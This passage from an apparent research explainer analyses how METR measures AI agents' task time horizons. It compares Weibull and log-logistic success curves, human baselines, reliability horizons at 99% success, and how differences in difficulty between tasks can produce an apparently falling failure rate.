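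These failures can raise or lower κ. Suppose 30% of attempts fail for reasons unrelated to task length. Removing them raises the human success rate to 71% at an hour and a half and 31% at 12 hours, and κ rises from 0.37 to 0.59, about the same as an agent's. But if people gave up mostly on the long tasks, better-motivated baseliners would have a flatter curve. If their success rate were 35% at 12 hours instead of 22%, and unchanged at an hour and a half, κ would be 0.20. METR has not published a breakdown of human failures by task length that would show which correction is more accurate.

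The comparison between humans and agents is very sensitive to how often humans are assumed to succeed at long tasks. In METR's original fit, the slopes of Claude Opus 4.5 and the baseliners are almost equal, so their curves cross only at 444 billion minutes, and the agent is ahead on every task of practical length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* supposes that better-paid humans would succeed at half of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. The curves would then cross at 36 minutes, and humans would be ahead on all longer tasks.

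The differences in skill that Ord mentioned in 2025 could also produce a low human κ. If half the baseliners had a constant hazard rate with a half-life of 27 minutes, and the other half had a constant rate with a half-life of ten hours, together they would succeed at 50% of 90-minute tasks and 22% of 12-hour tasks. This is what METR observed, yet no individual's hazard rate falls in this example. The gap between the two groups is large, but familiarity with a task can make nearly as much difference. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real bugs from one of METR's code repositories, the repository's maintainers were five to 18 times faster than the contractors.

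METR sets task lengths using only successful attempts, which makes long tasks look shorter than they are, since the slower people often fail. Agents face the same task lengths, so this alone would not make their curve differ from the human one. But a task counts as baselined only if at least one person succeeded, and Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts at about four. A task with four attempts therefore needs a success rate of at least 25% to be included. If baseliners had only a 5% chance of success on some set of long tasks, those with at least one success in four attempts would show an average success rate of 27%. A human curve fitted only to baselined tasks would therefore level off at roughly the same height as METR's, however hard the long tasks were.

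RE-Bench has a similar effect at eight hours. Its pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours, so about half of them pass almost by definition. Including these attempts in a fit to the human data would raise the curve at one of the longest task lengths in the suite.

The human results on the shortest tasks come from METR's own staff, who succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks, or 95%. If these tasks typically take five seconds, a Weibull curve through that point and the 98-minute horizon has a κ of 0.36, very close to Hamilton's estimate. With 99% success, κ would be 0.60. In a fit that includes the SWAA tasks, about ten failures on questions that take a few seconds could therefore account for the difference between a human shape and an agent's.

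### Does κ measure error correction?

Even with perfect human data, a low κ would not show that people are better at correcting mistakes. Repairing a fixed share of mistakes lowers the hazard rate but leaves κ unchanged. To lower κ, a person would have to repair a larger share of their mistakes, or make fewer, as the task goes on. People may well do this as they come to understand a problem, but a payment scheme that encourages them to drop unpromising tasks early could produce the same fitted curve.

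The change from older to newer agents fits this argument. Kwa and colleagues found that newer agents recover from mistakes much better than older ones. If κ measured error correction, it should have fallen as agents improved. Hamilton found no such trend in κ, while λ fell by orders of magnitude. Better recovery seems to have reduced agents' failure rate at all task lengths.

### Whether agents differ from each other

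Hamilton's range of 0.6 to 0.9 might reflect real differences between agents or only noise. METR tested this in March 2026 by using its logistic curve to predict results on left-out task families. Predictions improved as the researchers pulled each agent's slope closer to the average, and were best when all agents had the same slope. This version predicted better than every other curve METR tried, on both squared error and likelihood. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on 26 models with 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the common slope did better on 11 of them.

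A common slope can predict best even when agents differ, if the differences are smaller than the error in estimating each slope separately. So the result does not show that all agents have the same shape. It does mean the data are too noisy to rank agents by κ, which is a simple explanation for why Hamilton found no relation between κ and capability.

The slopes vary across Zhao's fits. Zhao publishes 1/β, which ranges from 0.99 to 1.65 for the leading agents on the enlarged suite. The table converts these figures to β, and to the κ of a Weibull curve with the same steepness at the 50% horizon. A dash means that Zhao lists no value for that agent on the original suite.

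| Agent | 50% horizon, enlarged suite | β, original suite | β, enlarged suite | Matching κ, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 100 minutes | – | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 100 minutes | – | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| o3 | 188 minutes | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 218 minutes | – | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 241 minutes | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 minutes | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
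| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 336 minutes | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 465 minutes | – | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 minutes | – | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,029 minutes | – | 0.67 | 0.48 |

GPT-5's β fell from 1.11 to 0.79 when METR changed the tasks, although the model was the same. That drop of 0.32 is equal to most of the difference in β between the steepest and flattest agents on the enlarged suite. The corresponding κ values on that suite are mostly near 0.6, as Ord described, while the original suite gives values between 0.64 and 0.80 for the four agents measured on both suites. The change of tasks may therefore explain why Ord's summary is lower than Hamilton's January range.

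The three agents with the longest horizons have the flattest curves, with matching κ between 0.44 and 0.50, compared with 0.40 for humans on the same conversion. The best agents may be acquiring a human shape, but the evidence is limited. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* had already reported that slopes were getting flatter with each generation, but release date explained only about 30% of the variation, and the trend across all companies was statistically significant only with Claude Opus 4.5 included.

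But there are reasons to expect flat fitted curves for strong agents whatever the true shape. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so these agents fail too few long tasks to determine the right-hand side of the curve, and occasional failures on easy tasks have more influence on the slope. A flatter curve lengthens the estimated 50% horizon, so the fitting itself produces part of the link between long horizons and low β.

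Errors in task lengths also flatten the fitted curves. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third of a task's true length and three times that length. To correct for such errors, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. In the Weibull fit for Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. The correction raises the κ implied by the horizons from about 0.50 to 0.66, which is well within the range of earlier agents. METR considers the size of this correction very uncertain. It also applied the correction only to agents. The human curve uses the same kind of task lengths, so correcting it would probably make it steeper too.

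Neither test of the common slope included the human attempts, so they don't show whether the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 would persist on held-out tasks.

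## What the fitted curves predict for very short and very long tasks

Near an agent's 50% horizon, the value of κ makes little difference. On tasks half as long as the horizon, a Weibull curve gives a success rate of 71% with κ = 1, 63% with κ = 0.6 and 58% with κ = 0.37. The predictions differ much more on tasks many times shorter or longer than the horizon. Those tasks matter to someone who needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100, or who wants to know whether it has any chance at a project far beyond its horizon.

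### Horizons at other success rates

On a task m times as long as the 50% horizon, the Weibull curve gives a success rate of 0.5^(m^κ). To find T_p, the task length at which the success rate is p, set this expression equal to p and take logarithms. That gives m^κ = ln p / ln 0.5, and so

T_p / T50 = (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/κ)

With κ = 1, this is the formula behind Ord's 2025 predictions. For a 99% success rate, the expression in brackets is about 1/69. A κ of 0.6 raises it to the power 1.67 and a κ of 0.37 to the power 2.7, so the 99% horizon shrinks very quickly as κ falls.

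| Shape κ | Success rate at a tenth of the 50% horizon | Success rate at ten times the 50% horizon | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 0.1% | 1/69 |
| 0.6 | 84% | 6% | about 1/1,160 |
| 0.37 | 74% | 20% | about 1/93,000 |

A lower κ predicts a higher success rate on long tasks and a lower one on short tasks, because all three curves have the same cumulative hazard, 0.69, at the 50% horizon and differ only in how early it builds up. With a constant hazard rate, 10% of it builds up in the first tenth of the horizon length, compared with 25% for κ = 0.6 and 43% for κ = 0.37. More early hazard means more failures on short tasks. The hazard rate is then lower at the horizon, so the success rate falls more slowly beyond it.

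Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. Its 99% horizon is 35 minutes if κ is 1, two minutes if κ is 0.6, and 1.5 seconds if κ is 0.37. Its 10% horizon is 133 hours if κ is 1, nearly 300 hours if κ is 0.6, and over 1,000 hours if κ is 0.37.

The higher success rates on long tasks make repeated attempts worthwhile only if the agent can succeed at a task it has already failed. If every task at ten times the horizon gave an agent with κ = 0.6 the same 6% chance on every attempt, it would need about 16 attempts on average to succeed once, while an agent with a constant hazard rate would need about 1,000. But the agent might instead solve six tasks in a hundred every time and the other 94 never, and then repeating a failed attempt would achieve nothing.

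A κ below 1 also lengthens the wait for reliable agents. With κ = 0.6, the 99% horizon is ten doublings behind the 50% horizon instead of six, so Ord's estimated delay of four years grows to about six. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the delay is about three years.

These delays are based on κ staying constant as agents improve. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which would be true if only the scale changed. But the agents with the longest horizons also have the flattest fitted curves, and a small fall in κ can shorten the horizons at high success rates despite a large gain in the 50% horizon. If a new agent has twice the 50% horizon of an old one but a κ of 0.5 instead of 0.6, its 99% horizon is about half as long.

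The same sensitivity makes any single prediction of a 99% horizon doubtful. Hamilton's range of shape parameters for leading agents, from 0.6 to 0.9, puts the 99% horizon anywhere between 1/1,160 and 1/110 of the 50% horizon. Even this tenfold range is valid only if the Weibull curve is the right one.

### The log-logistic curve far from the midpoint

METR's log-logistic curve has the same height and slope at the 50% horizon as a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 when β is 0.83. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope at about 0.6 per doubling of task length, which gives a similar β of 0.87.

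| Task length as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 96% | 98% |
| 1/10 | 84% | 87% |
| 1/2 | 63% | 64% |
| 2 | 35% | 36% |
| 10 | 6% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 2% |

Between half the horizon and twice the horizon, the Weibull and log-logistic curves differ by about one percentage point. At 100 times the horizon, the log-logistic success rate is more than a thousand times the Weibull one. A Weibull curve with the human shape of 0.37 also gives about the log-logistic rate at that length. So an agent's success rate near its horizon isn't enough to tell whether it would almost never finish a task 100 times longer or would finish one in 50.

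On long tasks, the Weibull success rate falls much faster than the log-logistic one. When task length increases from ten to 100 times the horizon, the log-logistic success rate falls by a factor of about six. The Weibull success rate falls by a factor of about 3,700, because the cumulative hazard quadruples and the success rate decreases exponentially with it.

The log-logistic and Weibull curves differ less on short tasks. Shortening a task from a tenth to a hundredth of the horizon divides the log-logistic failure rate by about six and the Weibull failure rate by just under four. The Weibull curve therefore gives lower success rates at both ends. Hamilton considers the lower rates more realistic for short tasks, because even the best systems make occasional random errors on easy work, and argues that the logistic curve creates an illusion of perfection there. METR similarly criticizes its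 own curve for predicting success with extreme confidence on very short tasks that agents occasionally fail.

### Which curve fits the data better

The two curves fit the data about equally well. Hamilton found that, by the Bayesian information criterion, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven of the 14 language models and the log-logistic curve for the other seven. In Hamilton's hierarchical model, the log-logistic curve scored slightly better on the same criterion.

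The common-slope logistic curve's advantage in METR's test on left-out task families came from using one slope for all agents. METR's list of alternatives doesn't include a Weibull curve with one κ for all agents, so the test doesn't show that the logistic form is better than the Weibull form.

Nguyen and Fithian improved on the common-slope logistic curve by letting difficulty rise unevenly with the logarithm of task length, along a flexible curve shared by all agents. METR had tried a separate flexible curve for each agent without beating the common slope, and Nguyen and Fithian think this was because the curves were fitted separately. Their improvement is evidence against both simple curves, since neither can reproduce the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes.

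Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon METR had measured by March 2026. Using a Weibull curve instead of an ordinary logistic one hardly changes its estimated horizon at 50% or 80% success. The table shows the estimates before and after METR's correction for errors in the task lengths. The uncorrected figures are approximate, because most of them were calculated from the corrected horizons and METR's percentage changes.

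| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Corrected 50% horizon | Corrected 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 7.1 hours | 85 minutes |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 7.9 hours | 90 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 6.8 hours | 74 minutes |

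The uncorrected 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across all the reasonable methods that METR tried, and the 80% horizon varied by a factor of two. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR removed the 34 publicly available tasks, the agent's 50% horizon on the logistic fit fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the agent had done so well on the five RE-Bench problems. The original estimate also had a very wide confidence interval, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy," according to Understanding AI.

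The fits are so similar that a preference for one curve has to rest on other grounds. Ord slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible before considering the data, and Hamilton also finds it the more natural account of how agents fail. Both are thinking of an agent that moves through a task and may fail at any point. Their preference is reasonable if the fitted curve describes such a process, but much less justified if the curve mainly reflects differences between tasks.

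### How large is the gap at 99%?

Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. Hamilton gives ratios of ten and 100 but attaches the same success rate, 99.9%, to both, so one of the percentages must be a misprint. If Hamilton meant a tenfold gap at 99% and a hundredfold gap at 99.9%, Ord's figure is roughly in line. If Hamilton meant 99.9% and 99.99%, Ord's figure does not fit, because his twentyfold gap at 99% is larger than Hamilton's tenfold gap at the higher success rate of 99.9%.

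For a typical agent, the formulas give a smaller gap than Ord's factor of 20 at 99%. When the two curves have the same horizon and slope at the midpoint, and κ is 0.6, the Weibull horizon is shorter by a factor of five at 99%, 13 at 99.9% and 39 at 99.99%. A factor of 20 at 99% would require a κ of about 0.31, lower than even the human value. Curves fitted to real data need not match at the midpoint, so some pairs could differ by as much as Ord's figure, but this isn't a general property of the two families.

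The gap is smaller still in METR's fits for Claude Opus 4.6. Extrapolating the uncorrected curves from their 50% and 80% horizons gives a 99% horizon of about eight seconds for the Weibull and 19 seconds for the logistic. The curves nearly agree at both 50% and 80%, so they tend to differ less at 99% than curves that agree only around the midpoint.

Both figures are very short for an agent with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and they depend heavily on a few failures. When METR gave the agent perfect scores on all tasks under 15 minutes, its logistic 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. A logistic curve through those two horizons has a 99% horizon of roughly four minutes, more than ten times the original figure. Removing the failures on easy tasks changes the 99% horizon far more than switching between the two curves.

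When one curve is fitted to the whole range, results at one end also affect the predictions at the other. METR explains that an agent that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The new successes on long tasks flatten the two-parameter curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks even if the agent does just as well on them as before. This affects a 99% horizon even more than an 80% horizon.

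Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", and the size of these discrepancies supports him. People need reliability of around 99% for much useful work.

### What it would take to measure the ends

METR estimates that directly measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The whole suite has 228. So many are needed because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would still have a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure. The tasks must also differ from each other, because hundreds of similar tasks could all miss the kind of problem that would make the agent fail in real use.

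To measure a 99% horizon, broken tasks and scoring errors would have to affect far fewer than 1% of the tasks. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could pass more than 98% of them, so every agent's 99% horizon would be zero. A small chance of failing any task, however simple, would cap an agent's success rate in the same way. METR's capped logistic curve, which never exceeds 99.5%, has a 99% horizon less than half as long as that of the uncapped curve with β = 0.83, and it has no 99.9% horizon. METR based the cap on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, but did not choose the exact value carefully.

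The number of tasks needed to distinguish the two curves grows quickly as success rates rise. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally somewhat independent of each other, where failure rates are around 0.01%. Collecting that many very short tasks might be feasible, but Hamilton points out that they differ in kind from long tasks, so the failure rate on them may be a poor guide to the failure rate on longer ones.

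METR's January 2026 suite contains no tasks over 30 hours, which is two and a half times the horizon of an agent with a 12-hour horizon. At 30 hours, the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives that agent a 30% chance of success, and the matching log-logistic curve gives 32%. Telling the two curves apart at that length would take thousands of independent runs. Predictions for this agent on tasks of several hundred hours are therefore pure extrapolation.

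Older agents have shorter horizons, so the suite covers much more of the right-hand side of their curves. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at four minutes, and an eight-hour task is 120 times as long. If GPT-4 made eight attempts at each of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, the log-logistic curve with β = 0.83 would predict a few successes in about 250 runs, and the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 would predict none. These runs could in principle test the curves, but a single task that is unusually easy for its length could decide the result, because an agent that solves such a task once will probably solve it again.

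Results on the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 could also show which curve fits better for stronger agents. At 25 times the horizon, or 300 hours for an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 predicts under 1% success and the matching log-logistic curve about 6%. However, the lengths of the added tasks are estimates. If some tasks are much shorter than estimated, agents will succeed at them more often than they would at tasks of the estimated length, and the log-logistic curve, which has the fatter tail, will seem to fit better.

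### Should two agents share a long task?

A falling hazard rate appears to mean that handing the second half of a task to a fresh agent would bring back the high initial risk.

Suppose a job is as long as an agent's 50% horizon, so one agent has an even chance of finishing it. With κ = 0.6, the success rate on a task half as long is 63%. If two fresh agents each do half the job and both must succeed, their chance is 63% of 63%, or 40%. The log-logistic curve with β = 0.83 gives 41%. With a constant hazard rate, each half has a 71% success rate, so the chance of completing both is still 50%. Under the Weibull model, splitting a job into n equal parts multiplies the cumulative hazard by n^(1−κ), so with κ = 0.6, ten fresh agents doing a tenth of the job each would all succeed only 18% of the time.

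The 40% figure assumes that the fitted curve describes the course of a single task. Suppose two jobs of the same length each have a constant hazard rate, and that one has a 90% chance of success and the other 10%. Their average success rate is 50%. At half the length, the easy job would succeed 95% of the time and the hard job 32%, for an average of 63%. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives the same two averages, even though neither job's hazard rate falls.

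But splitting each job between two agents doesn't change the success rate here. Two agents sharing the easy job succeed 90% of the time (95% of 95%), and two sharing the hard job succeed 10% of the time, so the average is still 50%. Squaring the overall 63% gives the wrong answer because it treats the two halves of a job as if they came from different jobs, when they are either both easy or both hard.

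If the hazard rate rises within each task, splitting the job would help. With a within-task shape k of 1.5, two agents each doing half would finish the job 61% of the time, compared with 50% for one agent. The same fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore consistent with splitting helping, hurting or making no difference. One experiment suggests that it helps. When Zhao re-asked the second half of a long calculation as a new task, the error rate dropped to that of a short task.

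The arithmetic also leaves out the effects of the handover. A second agent would have to learn what the first one had tried, and might misunderstand it, but it would also be free of the first agent's accumulated notes and false leads. A survival curve fitted to whole tasks contains no information about either effect.

Checking the work at the halfway point would matter more than changing agents. If a reliable check showed whether the first half was correct, the agents could repeat each half until it succeeded. With κ = 0.6, they would do about 1.6 jobs' worth of work on average for each finished job, compared with two for an agent that had to restart the whole job after every failure. Splitting with a check saves work for any κ above zero, because each half has a higher success rate than the whole job.

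That saving again assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which GPT-5's results near its horizon contradict. If an agent cannot do one half of a task at all, more attempts will not complete the task. A check halfway through will reveal the problem sooner if the agent cannot do the first half, or confirm that the first half is sound if it cannot do the second.

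## How a fitted failure rate can fall when no single task's does

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. Averaging them can produce a hazard rate that falls with task length, even if the rate stays level or rises within every task. This could also explain the κ of about 0.6 that Hamilton and Ord took as a sign that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

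### Two kinds of task

Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are hard for an agent and half are easy. It fails at a constant rate of 2 per hour on the hard ones and 0.2 per hour on the easy ones, so its half-life is 21 minutes on hard tasks and about three and a half hours on easy ones. Its overall success rate on tasks of t hours is

S(t) = ½e^(−2t) + ½e^(−0.2t)

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Overall success | Hard tasks' share of successes | Pooled hazard rate per hour |
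|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.10 |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 90% | 64% | 29% | 0.72 |
| 1 hour | 14% | 82% | 48% | 14% | 0.46 |
| 2 hours | 1.8% | 67% | 34% | 3% | 0.25 |
| 4 hours | 0.03% | 45% | 22% | 0.1% | 0.20 |

The pooled hazard rate falls from 1.1 to about 0.25 over two hours, although neither kind of task has a falling rate. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the general formula for two groups:

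λ(t) = π(t)λ₁(t) + [1 − π(t)]λ₂(t)

Here π(t) is the first group's share of the survivors at time t. At the start, hard tasks make up half of the pool, and the pooled rate is midway between 2 and 0.2. By two hours, they make up about 3% of the survivors, so the pooled rate is close to the easy tasks' rate.

A Weibull curve through the success rates at 30 minutes and two hours has a κ of 0.62, close to the value Ord describes as typical of AI agents. Someone who saw only the overall success rates would conclude that this agent's risk falls as it works.

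The fitted failure rate can fall this way even when the data don't follow the same tasks through time. METR's two-hour tasks are different from its 30-minute ones, and each length includes easy and hard tasks. As length increases, the agent's success rate on the hard tasks soon gets close to zero and has little further to fall. The average success rate then declines at the slower pace of the easy tasks.

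The pooled curve can still give good forecasts. Suppose the agent has survived the first hour of a two-hour task, and nobody knows whether the task is easy or hard. Under the prefix assumption, its chance of surviving the second hour is 72%, compared with 48% for the first. The chance rises only because surviving the first hour is evidence that the task is probably easy. Someone who knew that the task was hard would put the chance at 14% for either hour. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, describes this as an evidential increase in robustness without a causal one.

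### The effect in demography and in Ord's own work

The demographers Vaupel, Manton and Stallard studied the same problem in human mortality in 1979, in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*. They used "frailty" for a person's unobserved susceptibility to death. Frail people tend to die first, so the survivors at any age are hardier than the original group. Vaupel and colleagues concluded that methods that ignore these differences underestimate how fast individuals age. Engineers knew of the effect earlier. According to *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020), Proschan introduced mixtures of populations in 1963 in which each population has a constant failure rate but the overall rate falls.

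One of Vaupel and Yashin's examples is reoffending. The longer former prisoners have been out, the lower their rate of return to crime. Gradual reform could produce this decline, but it would also appear if some had reformed completely before release and the others never would, with a constant risk in each group.

In another of their examples, half of a batch of devices are "lemons" that break down at a high, constant rate, and the other half start with a very low rate that rises steadily. The batch's overall rate falls at first because the lemons break down and drop out. An engineer who stopped watching early would see only a decline, even though no device was becoming safer. Vaupel and Yashin warn that mistaking the group's pattern for the individual's can lead to bad policy. Hamilton's suggestion that developers train agents to lower their hazard rate during a task is open to this objection,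 because it assumes the fitted curve describes what happens within a task.

In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord worked out that if the constant rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the pooled hazard rate eventually approaches 1/t, as under the strict Lindy rule. This remains true, up to a constant factor, when every individual's hazard rate rises as a power of time, but not when individual rates rise exponentially, as they do in old age. The result also requires some rates to be arbitrarily close to zero. If there is a minimum rate, the pooled rate levels off, as it does at 0.2 in the two-group example.

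Ord therefore had the argument before proposing a constant hazard rate for AI agents. In the 2025 paper, Ord applied it to pooled humans and, in a footnote, to tasks, where every task could have a constant hazard rate even if the average didn't show it. Ord's February 2026 post doesn't return to this possibility.

### Any such curve could come from constant rates

Real tasks don't come in just two kinds, and a two-group mixture only roughly resembles a Weibull curve. In November 2026, Zhao proved that mixtures of constant-hazard curves can exactly match any Weibull curve with κ at most 1 and any log-logistic curve with β at most 1.

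The proof relies on the signs of the derivatives of exponential decay. The curve e^(−rt) is positive, its first derivative is negative, its second is positive, and the signs keep alternating. An average of such curves has the same property. Bernstein's theorem states the converse, that any curve that starts at 1 and whose successive derivatives alternate in sign in this way is an average of constant-rate curves.

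Zhao then checks that the derivatives of the fitted curves alternate in sign. A Weibull curve is e^(−u), with u = (t/s)^κ. The derivatives of e^(−u) with respect to u alternate in sign. When κ is at most 1, u increases with t, and the derivatives of its rate of increase also alternate in sign. A standard result then shows that the Weibull curve has the property as a function of t. The same argument works for the log-logistic curve, which is 1/(1+u), with u = (t/h)^β. The property fails for exponents above 1, because the hazard rate of those curves rises, at least at the start, and an average of constant-rate curves can never have a rising hazard rate.

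If hazard rates vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average success rate at length t is h/(h+t), which is METR's curve with β = 1. With a 50% horizon h of one hour, the hardest tenth of tasks would have half-lives under 18 minutes, and the easiest tenth over 6.6 hours.

Zhao also simulated an agent whose hazard rate was constant within each task but varied from task to task. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a κ of 0.532, lower than the typical value Ord reported for real agents.

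### A fitted κ is only a lower limit

Zhao's other result allows the hazard rate to change within a task. In this frailty model, the agent's chance of success on a task of length t is

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

The within-task shape k is the same for every task. Each task also has a frailty Z, which is large if the task is hard for its length. Zhao assumes that Z has the same distribution at every task length. A Weibull curve with shape κ can then arise if and only if k is at least κ.

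To see why, let u = (t/s)^k. The average of e^(−Zu) over all tasks must equal the fitted curve, which in terms of u is exp(−cu^(κ/k)) for some constant c. If κ/k is 1 or less, a positive stable distribution for Z gives exactly this average. If κ/k is above 1, the curve is flat at u = 0. The steepness of the average there equals the mean of Z, so the mean would have to be zero. Since Z can't be negative, it would be zero for every task, and the agent would never fail.

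A fitted κ of 0.6 therefore shows only that k is at least 0.6. The hazard rate within a task may fall (k between 0.6 and 1), stay constant (k = 1) or rise (k above 1). More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because they all predict the same success rate at every task length.

They do require different amounts of variation between tasks. In the frailty model, a task with frailty Z behaves like a typical task Z^(1/k) times as long. If Z has a positive stable distribution, the logarithm of this multiple has a variance of (π²/6)(1/κ² − 1/k²). The table applies this formula to a fitted κ of 0.6.

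| Within-task shape k | Hazard rate within each task | Effect of one standard deviation of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Falls | None: all tasks of the same length are equally hard |
| 0.8 | Falls | Like making the task 4.1 times as long |
| 1 | Constant | Like making it 5.5 times as long |
| 1.5 | Rises | Like making it 7.1 times as long |
| 2 | Rises | Like making it 7.7 times as long |

Tasks with steeply rising hazard rates need to differ from each other only a little more than tasks with constant ones to produce a falling fitted rate. Positive stable distributions also have infinite means, so in every row but the top one a few tasks must be close to impossible whatever their length. That is plausible for this benchmark, since GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

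Zhao's lower limit depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length. If METR's long tasks were harder minute for minute than its short ones, the fitted curve would be steeper than the curve for any single task, and k could be below 0.6. The flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes suggests the mix changes with length, at least in that range.

The same result holds for log-logistic curves with β in place of κ, so a β above 1 would imply a rising hazard rate within tasks. Zhao's check on β works because METR's curve reaches 80% where (t/h)^β is 1/4. This means β is above 1 only if the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth, so β is below 1, which leaves all three possibilities open.

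For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio of METR's two published horizons is just over a quarter. If the log-logistic curve were exactly right, that would narrowly rule out a constant hazard rate, though rounding alone could move the ratio below a quarter. The corresponding limit for a Weibull curve is 0.32, so if that curve is right, the same horizons are compatible with a constant rate.

Under the frailty model, models with a β above 1 on METR's original suite, such as GPT-5, would have hazard rates that rise within a task, though Zhao gives no confidence intervals for these slopes. GPT-5's lower β on the enlarged suite is consistent with this because both values are lower limits on k, and a k of 1.5, for example, would satisfy both.

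### Why agents might share a shape

Differences between tasks would also explain two findings about κ that are puzzling if κ measures how an agent works. Hamilton found no relation between κ and capability, and METR's logistic curves predicted best when every agent had the same slope. Both findings would follow from the frailty model if a better agent's hazard rate is lower by the same proportion on every task. The better agent's curve then moves to the right along the logarithmic time axis and keeps its shape, which depends on k and on how much the tasks vary.

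The model also predicts that replacing some of the tasks can change an agent's slope even when the agent stays the same, as happened with GPT-5. The human curve should be flatter than an agent's, because it reflects differences between people as well as between tasks.

This evidence doesn't prove that κ comes from the mix of tasks, because a falling hazard rate shared by all agents would also give a common slope. The change in GPT-5's slope is harder to explain that way, though it could be partly noise.

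### How much tasks of the same length differ

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's enlarged suite, which Zhao cites, estimated the variation between tasks directly. It used an item-response model, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it and on a random amount that makes it easier or harder than other tasks of the same length.

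The random part was large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the multiple was about 23, so a ten-minute task could be as hard for AI as an average task lasting almost four hours.

This is close to the variation that a constant hazard rate would need. The frailty model with k = 1 requires a multiple of 5.5 to produce a κ of 0.6, but that figure comes from positive stable distributions, which include some extremely hard tasks. If difficulty instead follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 4.7-fold, and each task has a constant hazard rate, then the pooled curve is as steep at the 50% horizon as one with a κ of about 0.59. Variation between tasks could therefore account for all of the apparent decline. The comparison is rough, because the item-response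 model uses a logistic curve for each task rather than a constant hazard rate.

The reanalysis also estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty, but only 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random, because very hard tasks pull the average success rate down. METR's own estimate is about 15 minutes. METR's researchers replied that their curve is closer to the random-task version, since each fit includes every task of a given length, easy or hard.

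A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and thought the 4.7-fold figure was too high. If the estimated length of a task is wrong, the task looks unusually easy or hard for its length, and the reanalysis counts the error as a difference in difficulty. The statistician's own model, which treated estimated and measured lengths separately, gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, instead of many times shorter.

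METR later measured these errors. Even if every length in the suite were an estimate, removing errors of the size METR found would reduce the 4.7-fold figure only to about 3.1. With that much variation and a constant hazard rate in each task, κ would still be about 0.7. So differences in difficulty probably explain much of the gap between 1 and 0.6, though perhaps not all.

Nguyen and Fithian, whose item-response model also gives each task its own difficulty, found that human time is a good guide to difficulty over the suite as a whole. Tasks of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty. METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a factor of about 100,000, so a typical three- or fivefold error doesn't hide the overall trend. That error matters much more for the shape of the curve, because an agent's success rate goes from high to low over a much narrower range of lengths.

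### Errors in task lengths

Errors in recorded task lengths flatten the curve in almost the same way as differences in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate, and METR records a two-hour task as lasting one hour. The agent faces two hours' worth of risk in one recorded hour, so its apparent hazard rate on that task is twice the true rate. If a suite lists some tasks as too short and others as too long, the apparent hazard rate will vary between tasks even if the true rate is the same for all of them.

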